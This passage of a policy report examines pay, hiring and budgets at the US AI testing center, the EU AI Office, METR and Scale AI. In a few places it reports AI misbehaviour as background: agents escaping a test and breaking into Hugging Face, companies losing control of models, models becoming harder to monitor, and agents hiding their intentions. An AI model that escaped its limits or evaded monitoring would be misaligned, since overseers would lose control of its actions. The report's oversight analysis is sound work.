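The 33 employees in the second row are close to the number implied by Transformer's comparison with AISI, which suggests that IFP's cost assumptions are about right. If the center lost the loan and nothing replaced it, it would lack the money for about 11 of them. That could explain why none of its teams was hiring on the last day of the fiscal year, although the search for a new director and the White House's plans for the center may also have delayed hiring.

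The $84 million estimate is less certain. IFP wants the center to grow, and the Action Plan recommends most of the center's tasks without making them legally binding, so a future administration could drop some of them. But IFP may also have set some costs too low. It budgeted less than $6 million for computing power and assumed the same salary for everyone, which overstates pay for administrative staff and understates it for the senior researchers who would lead the teams.

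The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for more testing of American and Chinese models. It prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos, whose export the government later restricted. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money, ABC News reported. Companies have practical reasons to support more funding, since knowledgeable officials can test a model quickly and are less likely to misjudge what it can do and block it.

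Congress has been slower to act. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would raise the center's funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that some members wanted to authorize much more, but a House rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Great American AI Act, a separate draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorize $100 million. They had not introduced it by July, and most Democrats objected to a section that would override state AI laws. Even if either bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorization only permits spending.

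### NIST's power to pay up to $292,300

NIST has several ways to pay more than the ordinary ceiling. It can place senior researchers in the federal category for scientific and professional posts, which pays up to $228,000 at some agencies. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" for certain jobs, and Salvador and colleagues suggest using it to pay some AI experts more than the government's usual limit on total pay.

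Only NIST has the most generous pay power. Under section 275 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary can appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals to NIST without following the normal laws on hiring and pay. Their basic salary can be as high as the Vice President's official salary, which is $292,300 in 2026. This is $95,100, or 48 percent, above the ordinary ceiling. The pay power that Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 adds only 6.3 percent for someone at that ceiling.

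A salary of $292,300 is still far below typical pay at an AI company. It would be more attractive to someone at a university or non-profit research group, who may have no company shares to give up. It could also persuade an employee paid at the ordinary ceiling to stay despite a moderately better offer elsewhere.

The power covers at most 15 people across all of NIST, so the center has to share the posts with laboratories in fields such as computer chips and quantum computing, which also compete with industry for staff. Filling all 15 posts at the center at the maximum rate would cost nearly $4.4 million a year in salaries alone, more than two-fifths of its usual $10 million budget. It is not clear how many posts NIST has filled or how many have gone to AI researchers.

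The authority also expires on August 9, 2027, five years after Congress created it. The section does not specify whether people already appointed would keep their salaries, whereas the nuclear regulator's law guarantees that its employees keep theirs. Unless Congress extends NIST's authority or settles this question, a researcher offered one of these posts in December 2026 can count on the higher salary for only about eight months.

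### Temporary staff and guests

The center can also borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centers and some non-profits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them work at a federal agency for a limited time, usually up to two years at first. They can remain employees of their home institution, which can share the cost with the agency. This avoids much of the pay problem for academics, because they do not have to accept a government salary.

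AI companies cannot lend staff under this law. Salvador and colleagues propose expanding a Pentagon exchange program that brings in people from private companies for fixed terms. Such an exchange would give the center researchers with recent knowledge of how companies build their models. But because these researchers would expect to return to their companies, the center could hardly let them judge their employer's model or a close competitor's.

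Other agencies can lend employees to the center without charging for them, or pay it to test models for them. IFP regards these as temporary solutions that could not support even its basic $26 million version of the center. Borrowed staff also need time to learn how the center runs its tests, and they take that knowledge with them when their terms end.

### Proposals to change the hiring and pay rules

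Members of Congress and outside groups have proposed several changes to federal hiring and pay. The table compares those that would raise pay or add special posts.

| Proposal | Who could hire | Posts | Highest salary | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | NIST | 30, up from 15 | Vice President's salary | Senate bill from 2026 |
| H.R. 7003 | Commerce's export control bureau | 25, for up to five years each | Vice President's salary | Introduced January 9, 2026 |
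| "Highly Qualified AI Experts" | Heads of agencies or their chief AI officers | Up to 20 | Outside the usual pay range | Think tank proposal, March 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* is the proposal that would help the center most directly. Its sponsors are Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The bill would double the number of special posts to 30 and extend the authority for them until December 30, 2035. The nine extra years would make the posts much easier to fill, since recruits could plan around the salary. All of NIST would still share the posts, and the pay limit would stay the same.

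The bill would also make it harder to use outside experts who are not federal employees. Before doing any AI work under the act, a contractor, consultant or fellow would have to certify that the work did not include duties reserved for government officials. The head of the agency would also have to sign the certification and send copies to the White House budget office and several committees of Congress. An inspector general would check every year who was paying these people and what they did. These rules would help reveal whether a company or donor was paying for influence over the tests, but the paperwork could discourage an agency from bringing in an expert for a few weeks.

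The second bill, H.R. 7003, would help the Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department. The bureau controls exports of advanced computer chips and other sensitive technology, and needs people who understand what those products can do. Representative Jefferson Shreve introduced the bill in January 2026, and it has not advanced, according to congress.wiki, a website that summarizes bills. The bureau would have to report each year on its hires and their pay, and the higher-pay authority would end after five years. If Congress passed this bill but let NIST's authority expire, the bureau could offer an AI expert up to $95,100 more than the ordinary pay ceiling, while the testing center could not.

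The "Highly Qualified AI Experts" proposal from Salvador and colleagues would probably help other agencies more than NIST, which already has 15 posts with freedom over both hiring and pay. Other agencies need AI experts to buy systems sensibly and check that they work, and few have anything like NIST's authority. But they would then compete with NIST for the few AI experts willing to work for the government.

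The AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in late 2025, mainly concerns recruitment. It would set up teams in agencies to recruit technical staff and have specialists help assess candidates. This could keep a personnel officer with no knowledge of AI from rejecting a good applicant, but it would not raise the pay ceiling.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced. More ambitious plans to recruit experts outside the civil service include a contracted AI laboratory, a foundation to support NIST and a reserve of part-time experts.

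### Why the center has stayed small

Pay probably isn't limiting the center's size now, since a shortage caused by low pay would leave it with vacancies it was trying to fill. AISI's growth supports this, because it built a technical staff of more than 100 with a top salary of £145,000 (roughly $190,000), including its allowance. That is slightly less than the American center can offer under ordinary federal rules.

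The comparison is not exact. AI researchers usually earn more in the United States, especially in San Francisco, so an American who joins the center may give up more money than a London researcher who joins AISI. The citizenship rule also leaves the center with fewer people to choose from. And the fact that some researchers accepted federal pay doesn't show how many refused it, so low pay could still be affecting the quality and experience of recruits. But AISI's record makes it hard to argue that a salary of nearly $200,000 could attract no more than 30 people in a much larger country.

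The lack of money for more staff is the more immediate limit. Raising salaries without raising the budget would shrink the center. If every employee earned $292,300 instead of $197,200, the cost per person would rise by about a fifth, and $10 million would support about 18 people instead of 22. The higher pay might attract better researchers, but fewer people would have to cover the center's 17 tasks.

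The center's budget depends partly on choices that officials could make without Congress. NIST spends about $1.1 billion a year on its core research, and IFP estimates that it can redirect roughly 70 percent of that. Raising the center's funding from $10 million to the $27 million the President requested would take about 2 percent of this flexible money. The increase would come from NIST's other laboratories, which have their own obligations. Still, the NIST director is also the center's acting director, and so is well placed to move the money.

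The American center's weak legal mandate explains less of its difference from Britain's AISI, which cannot compel companies to cooperate either. AISI grew because successive British governments gave it money and listened to it. The American center has had much less influence. Its staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline, but Transformer reports that their findings had little effect on that decision, which depended on rival presidential advisers. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a program for finding and fixing cybersecurity flaws, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

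Salvador and colleagues want Congress to establish the center in law so that a later administration cannot easily change its mission. A permanent legal basis would reassure recruits that their employer would still exist in a few years, but it would not have protected Burns. The Future of AI Innovation Act would require NIST to have such a center, but it would not give the center's head a fixed term, require the center to publish its tests of particular models, or give the center new enforcement powers.

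Filling the director's job would probably help more in the short term. A permanent director could argue for a larger budget, promise researchers that their work would matter, and settle whether they will work for NIST or the White House. But the job has become hard to fill, because the best candidates know the administration removed one director after four days and the next left after three months. Many of them have also worked at AI companies, which may now count against them.

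Pay would matter much more if the center's budget grew to the $84 million that IFP recommends. The center would have to find about 150 more people, all of them US citizens, after hiring some of those most willing to accept a federal salary. It would also need experienced researchers to lead much larger teams, and the pay gap with industry is widest for them. Thirty special posts could cover most of those leaders if NIST gave the center a large share. The present 15 might not be enough, and there may be none after August 2027.

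## The EU AI Office: fixed-term contracts on EU pay tables

AISI and the American center can test unreleased models only when companies agree to share them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power since August 2, 2026, to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models for testing, and order the companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

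The office received these powers without any new freedom over pay. It is part of an ordinary Commission department and hires under the staff rules that cover all EU institutions.

### Three kinds of employment

Permanent officials have usually passed an EU-wide competition and can stay until they retire. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a limited time or do highly specialized work. Their first contract lasts one to three years, and the Commission can extend it once for up to two more years, according to an AI Office vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025). Contract agents, who are on a lower pay table, start with a one-year contract and can stay for up to six years.

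Officials and people who have passed a competition get priority over outsiders for temporary agent jobs. The 2025 notice for a legal team leader listed grades AD5 to AD12 in the administrator group. An outsider would normally have started at AD5, the usual entry grade for graduates, even though applicants needed at least five years of legal experience. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 if, for instance, the labor market required it, and AD8 in very exceptional cases.

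Pay depends heavily on the type of contract. In the official tables on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, basic pay starts at €6,153 a month for AD5 and €7,876 for AD7. A contract agent with ten years' experience starts at €5,034. The office can therefore already pay some outside experts 56 percent more than contract agents by hiring them at AD7, without a change in the law. But the EU budget fixes the number of posts for officials and temporary agents. Contract agents do not use up those posts, so they are easier to hire in large numbers.

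All three groups must normally be EU citizens who know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to work in it. The Commission can make exceptions to the citizenship rule. In the best-known case, it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist in 2023, but she withdrew after President Macron and others objected to her nationality.

### The July 2026 call

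Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the office advertised for contract agents to help with enforcement. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated about 40 jobs during 2027 and set an application deadline of noon on September 8, 2026. The jobs are in four categories, and the grade within each depends on experience.

| Job | Work | Starting grades | Basic monthly pay |
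| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology specialist | Testing models, investigating possible breaches | 13, 14 or 16 | €4,449–€6,445 |
| Legal officer | Investigations, guidelines, advice on the AI Act | 13, 14 or 16 | €4,449–€6,445 |
| Operations specialist | Tracking companies' replies, deadlines and contracts | 13, 14 or 16 | €4,449–€6,445 |
| Paralegal | Legal research and case files | 8, 9 or 10 | €3,476–€4,449 |

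The salaries come from the common EU pay table, as reproduced in *Remuneration* (2025) by Fusion for Energy, an EU agency. The grades come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). Graduates with less than five years' experience start at grade 13, those with five to 17 years at grade 14, and those with more than 17 years at grade 16. According to euemployment.eu, a website for job seekers, someone who joins a month short of five years has to win promotion in a yearly exercise to move up, and does not do so automatically once the month has passed.

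This scale suits professions in which people improve steadily over decades, but it works badly for frontier AI, where the most useful experience was often gained in the past few years. A researcher who has spent six years training large models at a leading company starts at the same grade as a programmer with sixteen years of ordinary software work.

Applicants fill in a form for the AI Office and register in a database run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions. When a job comes up, the AI Office searches for the best matches. It may interview them, ask them to take EPSO's multiple-choice tests, or do both. Successful candidates then provide proof of their qualifications and have a medical examination. The first nine months of their 12-month initial contract are a probationary period.

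Someone who applied in September could therefore wait from four months to more than a year to start. The jobs also depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. An AI researcher with another offer would have little reason to wait. In a separate notice that summer, the European Commission (2026) also advertised for an administrative assistant whose tasks might include organizing interviews and screening applications for the new enforcement jobs.

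### What a technology specialist takes home

EU staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, according to information for applicants from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. The EU tax rates range from 8 to 45 percent and apply to salary after deductions for pension and insurance contributions and work expenses. People who move to Belgium for the job can usually get an expatriation allowance of 16 percent.

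The table estimates monthly pay for a single technology specialist who moves to Brussels and starts at grade 14. It uses the salary table from July 2025 and the higher pension contribution that took effect in July 2026.

| Item | Per month |
| --- | --- |
| Basic salary | €5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance (16%) | + €805 |
| Pension contribution (14.1%) | − €710 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance (estimate) | − €130 |
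| EU tax (estimate) | − €400 |
| Net pay | about €4,600 |

The estimates could be off by about €100. On the same basis, a recruit at grade 13 would take home about €4,100 and one at grade 16 about €5,800. Someone who already lived in Brussels would usually not get the expatriation allowance, which would cut take-home pay at grade 14 to about €3,800. Union Syndicale (2026), a union for EU staff, expected a raise of more than 3 percent at the end of the year, backdated to July.

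Family allowances would add about €1,600 a month to the pay of a grade 14 specialist with two children, including the extra expatriation allowance, and the children could attend the EU's multilingual schools. AISI pays the same salary with or without children. The EU's terms are therefore better suited to experienced researchers with families, though a one-year contract hardly justifies moving a family to another country.

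A private employer in Belgium would have to pay a single person roughly €100,000 a year before tax to match take-home pay of €4,600 a month. The office can therefore compete with many ordinary technology companies, but its pay is far below that of the leading AI companies. In 2025 the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary was about thirteen times the specialist's €70,000 a year in salary and expatriation allowance, or almost forty times with shares and benefits included. British income tax would reduce the salary ratio to about nine. Salaries in London are higher than in most EU cities, but a researcher on even a quarter of OpenAI's average salary would take home much more than at the AI Office.

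### How many people the office has

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned a staff of 140 and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Kroet (2024). A year later the office had 100 staff and hoped to reach 140 by the end of 2025. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125, Transformer reported, and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160.

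The AI Office did not reach that number. In a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July a Commission official said that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

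Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). So the unit probably did not grow much in the first months of enforcement.

Half of the office's staff work outside the two enforcement units, on subjects such as robotics, health and helping European companies adopt AI, so its total headcount of 145 is a poor measure of its ability to police AI model makers. The safety unit is closer in size to the American center than to AISI.

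The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would raise the two units from 72 people to about 110. These are probably the "approximately 40" jobs in the July call. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, described the office as already expanding by that number, but the posts still needed approval in the 2027 budget. Some of the new staff will take on new work, because the office now also supervises AI systems whose developers made the underlying model and AI systems inside very large online platforms, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains.

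Eight think tanks asked for an increase to 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 in the two units. In autumn 2026 he said that enforcement was still below the level he wanted and that the Commission's working methods could not keep up with AI.

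The difficulty is partly financial, because the AI Act has no general fee for model makers, and funding for new AI Office staff has to compete with everything else in the EU budget. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, much as Britain's nuclear regulator charges power companies.

### Two empty posts

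The office had filled all but two of its leading positions by June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). It still lacked a head of the AI safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, the jobs that most needed technical knowledge.

The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued that the Commission was very unlikely to find a leading AI scientist there. They pointed out that a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company. They also argued that good researchers would hesitate to join the office without a well-qualified scientist in charge.

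The Commission then advertised the job externally in November and December 2024. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it received dozens of applications, but the post was still empty the following May. An official said only that recruitment was continuing, and the Commission said it would prefer a European. Nobody has published the reasons for rejecting applicants or the number who withdrew, so it is unclear how much pay was to blame.

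Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that there were few European AI experts to begin with, that many had moved to the United States for higher pay, and that those who stayed tended to prefer cities like London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, thought hiring would take time because the jobs needed such unusual skills. These reasons explain the difficulty of filling the adviser's post better than the pay table alone, since the Commission pays its senior staff well compared with European universities.

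Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, became head of the safety unit in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the post had been vacant for about eighteen months, and the EU's rules on general-purpose models had applied since August. The adviser's post remained open until summer 2026, when the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that complex systems, including AI and autonomous systems, behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

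The office recruited more successfully for lower-level posts. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, Transformer reported. The safety unit attracted the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, which suggests that some people willing to work for a government preferred Britain's offer.

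### Experts from outside the office

The Commission can get advice from people it could not easily hire. On June 1, 2026, it announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to test models and which to classify as posing a systemic risk, and they can alert the AI Office to dangers it has missed.

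The European Commission's list of the 60 members includes 13 nationals of countries outside the EU. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to advise OpenAI on policy. Each country could have at most three members, which still restricted the choice, but far less than the citizenship rule does for staff. Most members work at universities, and all had to declare their interests.

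In October the panel held a special meeting on recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and on whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Such a panel can advise the office on what to look for, but its members have other jobs and cannot do much of the daily work. The office's staff still have to run the tests, read the companies' replies and turn the panel's advice into a decision that would survive a legal challenge.

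The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, also provides scientists whom the office would otherwise have to hire, but they are on the same EU pay tables. The Joint Research Centre's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency studies how online platforms and AI systems work and takes part in the AI Board, where EU countries coordinate enforcement, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos.

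The office can pay outside organizations for work that nobody in the EU institutions can do. The AI Act lets it commission independent evaluations of a model, which can include access to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

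Paying all 38 members of the safety unit €70,000 each would cost about €2.7 million a year, so the contracts were worth more than three years of such salaries. Outside firms can pay their researchers market rates, so contracting is the office's main way around the EU pay tables. It also creates problems of independence, and the office still needs staff who can judge the quality of the firms' tests.

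### Lawyers, investigators and the case for the present pay

Most Europeans would consider jobs at the AI Office well paid, though critics usually compare them with jobs at AI companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would count as good in any EU country and almost any other sector, but did not compete with what AI experts could earn. An academic researcher in Portugal or Poland could probably take home much more at the AI Office in Brussels.

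Enforcement also requires people other than AI researchers. Three of the four jobs in the July call are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If the office fined a company hundreds of millions of euros, the company would almost certainly go to court, where a procedural mistake could lose the case however good the technical evidence was. The Commission has handled competition cases against large companies for decades, and it has staffed them on EU salaries even though law firms in Brussels pay more.

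The office's first enforcement steps depended heavily on these skills. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent model makers formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and whether they had affected the EU. One difficult question about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is purely legal. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is uncertain how far the rules cover agents that escape from a test.

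Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Dozens of specialists could examine three or four companies in reasonable depth, but not the whole industry.

These are good reasons not to judge the office by its AI researchers alone, but they apply best to the early stages of a case, when officials ask questions and set deadlines. Later, officials have to decide whether the answers are true. An open letter to EU leaders in November argued that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rely on what companies report about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A lawyer can require a company to hand over its test results, but it takes an experienced AI researcher to notice that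 the company tested a weaker version of the model or left out the tests it was likely to fail.

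## Getting frontier AI expertise from outside the civil service

A government that can't hire enough experienced AI researchers can try to use people who work elsewhere. In the United States, think tanks have proposed a contracted AI laboratory, a reserve of part-time experts and a foundation that would accept private donations. Outside evaluators and firms already do some of the testing. These arrangements avoid many federal hiring and pay rules, but most of the experts and nearly all of the information they need are still at the AI companies.

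### A national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), like the weapons laboratories. A university or non-profit would run it and employ the researchers. The researchers would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, test American and foreign models for security risks, and advise officials on standards and export controls.

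The proposal's prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that is now Commerce's only FFRDC. The federation compares the cost of the full version to the Software Engineering Institute's budget of about $130 million. Neither version would train models as large as those of the leading companies, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing existing models takes only millions of dollars of computing a year.

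The federation argues that the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry, but it doesn't suggest any salaries. The table shows roughly how many people the laboratory could afford if everyone earned the same salary. These estimates include another $261,000 per person for all other costs, the amount implied by IFP's estimates for CAISSI.

| Salary per person | Staff on $30 million a year | Staff on $130 million a year |
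| --- | --- | --- |
| $195,200 (2025 General Schedule ceiling) | 66 | 285 |
| $500,000 (roughly the median for software engineers in the AI industry) | 39 | 171 |
| $695,000 (estimated 2026 limit on reimbursing contractors) | 31 | 136 |

In practice, salaries would vary. The smaller laboratory could employ about 50 people if it paid ten senior researchers at the reimbursement limit and everyone else $250,000. A package of $1 million or more would still need an exception to that limit.

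Pay below that limit may be enough to recruit good people. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, advertised a job in 2026 (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*) at $286,000 to $503,000. According to its *Careers* page, METR's base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, although a non-profit has no shares to offer. A Commerce laboratory could legally pay as much as METR, but it would be competing with METR for the same researchers.

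The federation also expects researchers to come for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results. But in June 2026 the White House restricted what CAISSI could publish, and it could do the same to a laboratory funded by the same department. Owning shares would be less of an obstacle than in the civil service, because the laboratory's staff would not be federal officials and the law that makes officials sell shares or recuse themselves would not apply to them directly. The laboratory would still need its own rule for researchers who owned stock in a company whose model it was testing.

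Before opening the laboratory, Commerce would have to show that no existing organization could meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, get the plan through a White House procurement office and then choose an operator. The process usually takes about 18 months, so a laboratory announced in January 2027 would open around the middle of 2028.

Commerce would also need officials able to judge the laboratory's work, and the federation expects CAISSI to provide them. But CAISSI has about 30 people and no permanent director, and the laboratory would probably recruit from it first, since a researcher could double their salary by moving. NNSA has the same problem with its contractors. The federation acknowledges that other agencies have been criticized for renewing FFRDC contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and for letting the centers take on work beyond their original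 purpose. Commerce would struggle to prevent either if its officials couldn't tell whether the laboratory's tests were any good.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR already does some of the work that a Commerce laboratory would do. It reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISSI's annual funding from Congress, though METR may spend it over several years. METR (2026) also told applicants for an infrastructure engineer job that it could likely sponsor a visa if they lacked US work authorization, whereas CAISSI's applicants have to be citizens.

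METR has taken no funding from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of the frontier companies. Its supporters include several charitable foundations and Britain's AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. But it relies heavily on free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models.

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. This took roughly half a year of one person's time, which would cost less than $300,000 even at the top salary METR advertised. CAISSI could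 afford a study of that size, but it would also need a company to open its records.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analyzing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

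Readers would want to see the rest of the evidence for a range that wide, but most of it is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outside experts still have to trust METR on much of the argument.

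Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is credible, since data on which research methods work would be valuable to a competitor. But the same right would let a company remove embarrassing evidence, and readers could not tell which kind of information had been removed. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. That report was about the risk of sabotage by AI models, while the 2026 study dealt with computing and research methods, which are much closer to trade secrets.

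METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though it relied on the company for access and Anthropic controlled publication. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it used. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

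In October Anthropic agreed to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. The AI companies that signed a White House accord have also pledged to work with independent evaluators. But these pledges are weaker than a law, and METR could not continue if a company withdrew its access.

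METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Few people inside any one company could compare all four companies' models. This access also makes METR an attractive target for spies. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

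Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full findings. A subpoena could get the documents, but Congress would also need people who understood them. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. It might be better for Anthropic to show the evidence to a few government researchers who had promised to keep it secret. Reactor companies already give the NRC confidential design information.

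### Scale AI's chemistry test

Governments can also get tests from commercial firms. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The questions are about procedures that could help someone make either a useful or a harmful product. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

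Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. Accuracy was generally about 50 percent, and the best models reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

CAISSI chose the subject, and the two organizations worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its private partner. CAISSI therefore probably spent little on DualChem beyond staff time. The first test came out 20 months after the partnership began, slightly longer than it takes to set up an FFRDC, though both organizations had other work during that time.

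Scale also has close ties to the companies whose models are tested this way. It built its business by preparing training data for AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025, a few months after the partnership with CAISSI began. There is no evidence that these ties affected DualChem. But a supplier in Scale's position has reasons to avoid tests on which its best customers do badly. Its staff could also leak the questions, even by accident, to colleagues who prepare training data. A model trained on the answers would score well even if it could not otherwise work them out.

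Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company had kept the questions private because models can learn widely distributed tests. That protects the test from AI companies, but it also prevents independent chemists from checking the questions. CAISI can get help with chemistry from its parent agency, NIST, which employs many chemists. Checking a firm's test of whether an AI agent was hiding its intentions would be much harder, because few people in government have studied that problem.

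The NRC forbids some contractors from working for a company on a subject they are reviewing for the agency. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the best suppliers, because the companies that build models are also the main customers for testing. For example, Anthropic has chosen as one of its evaluators the consulting firm Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. CAISSI could require suppliers to keep their testing staff separate from those who work for AI companies. It could also write some test questions itself and never show them to the supplier. If a model did much better on the supplier's questions than on CAISSI's, officials would know to check whether the supplier's questions had leaked.

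Fenkell said that Scale could easily build similar tests in any subject the government cared about, and that the government should analyze the results and decide what to do. This division of work is sensible because it saves CAISSI from writing thousands of questions, but CAISSI still needs researchers who know whether a score of 67 percent on a chemistry test is alarming.

### Reserves and short secondments

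The routes discussed so far provide regular testing, but a government may also need many experts at once. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Law & AI, considers crises in which officials would need outside help within days or weeks. For instance, an enemy might steal a powerful model, or an AI agent might escape its limits and spread across computer networks. According to the study, hiring hundreds of specialists permanently would be too expensive, and their knowledge would soon be out of date.

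It found three existing hiring powers that looked most promising:

| Route | Who can serve | Time and pay | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and FFRDCs | Up to two years, extendable to four; the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
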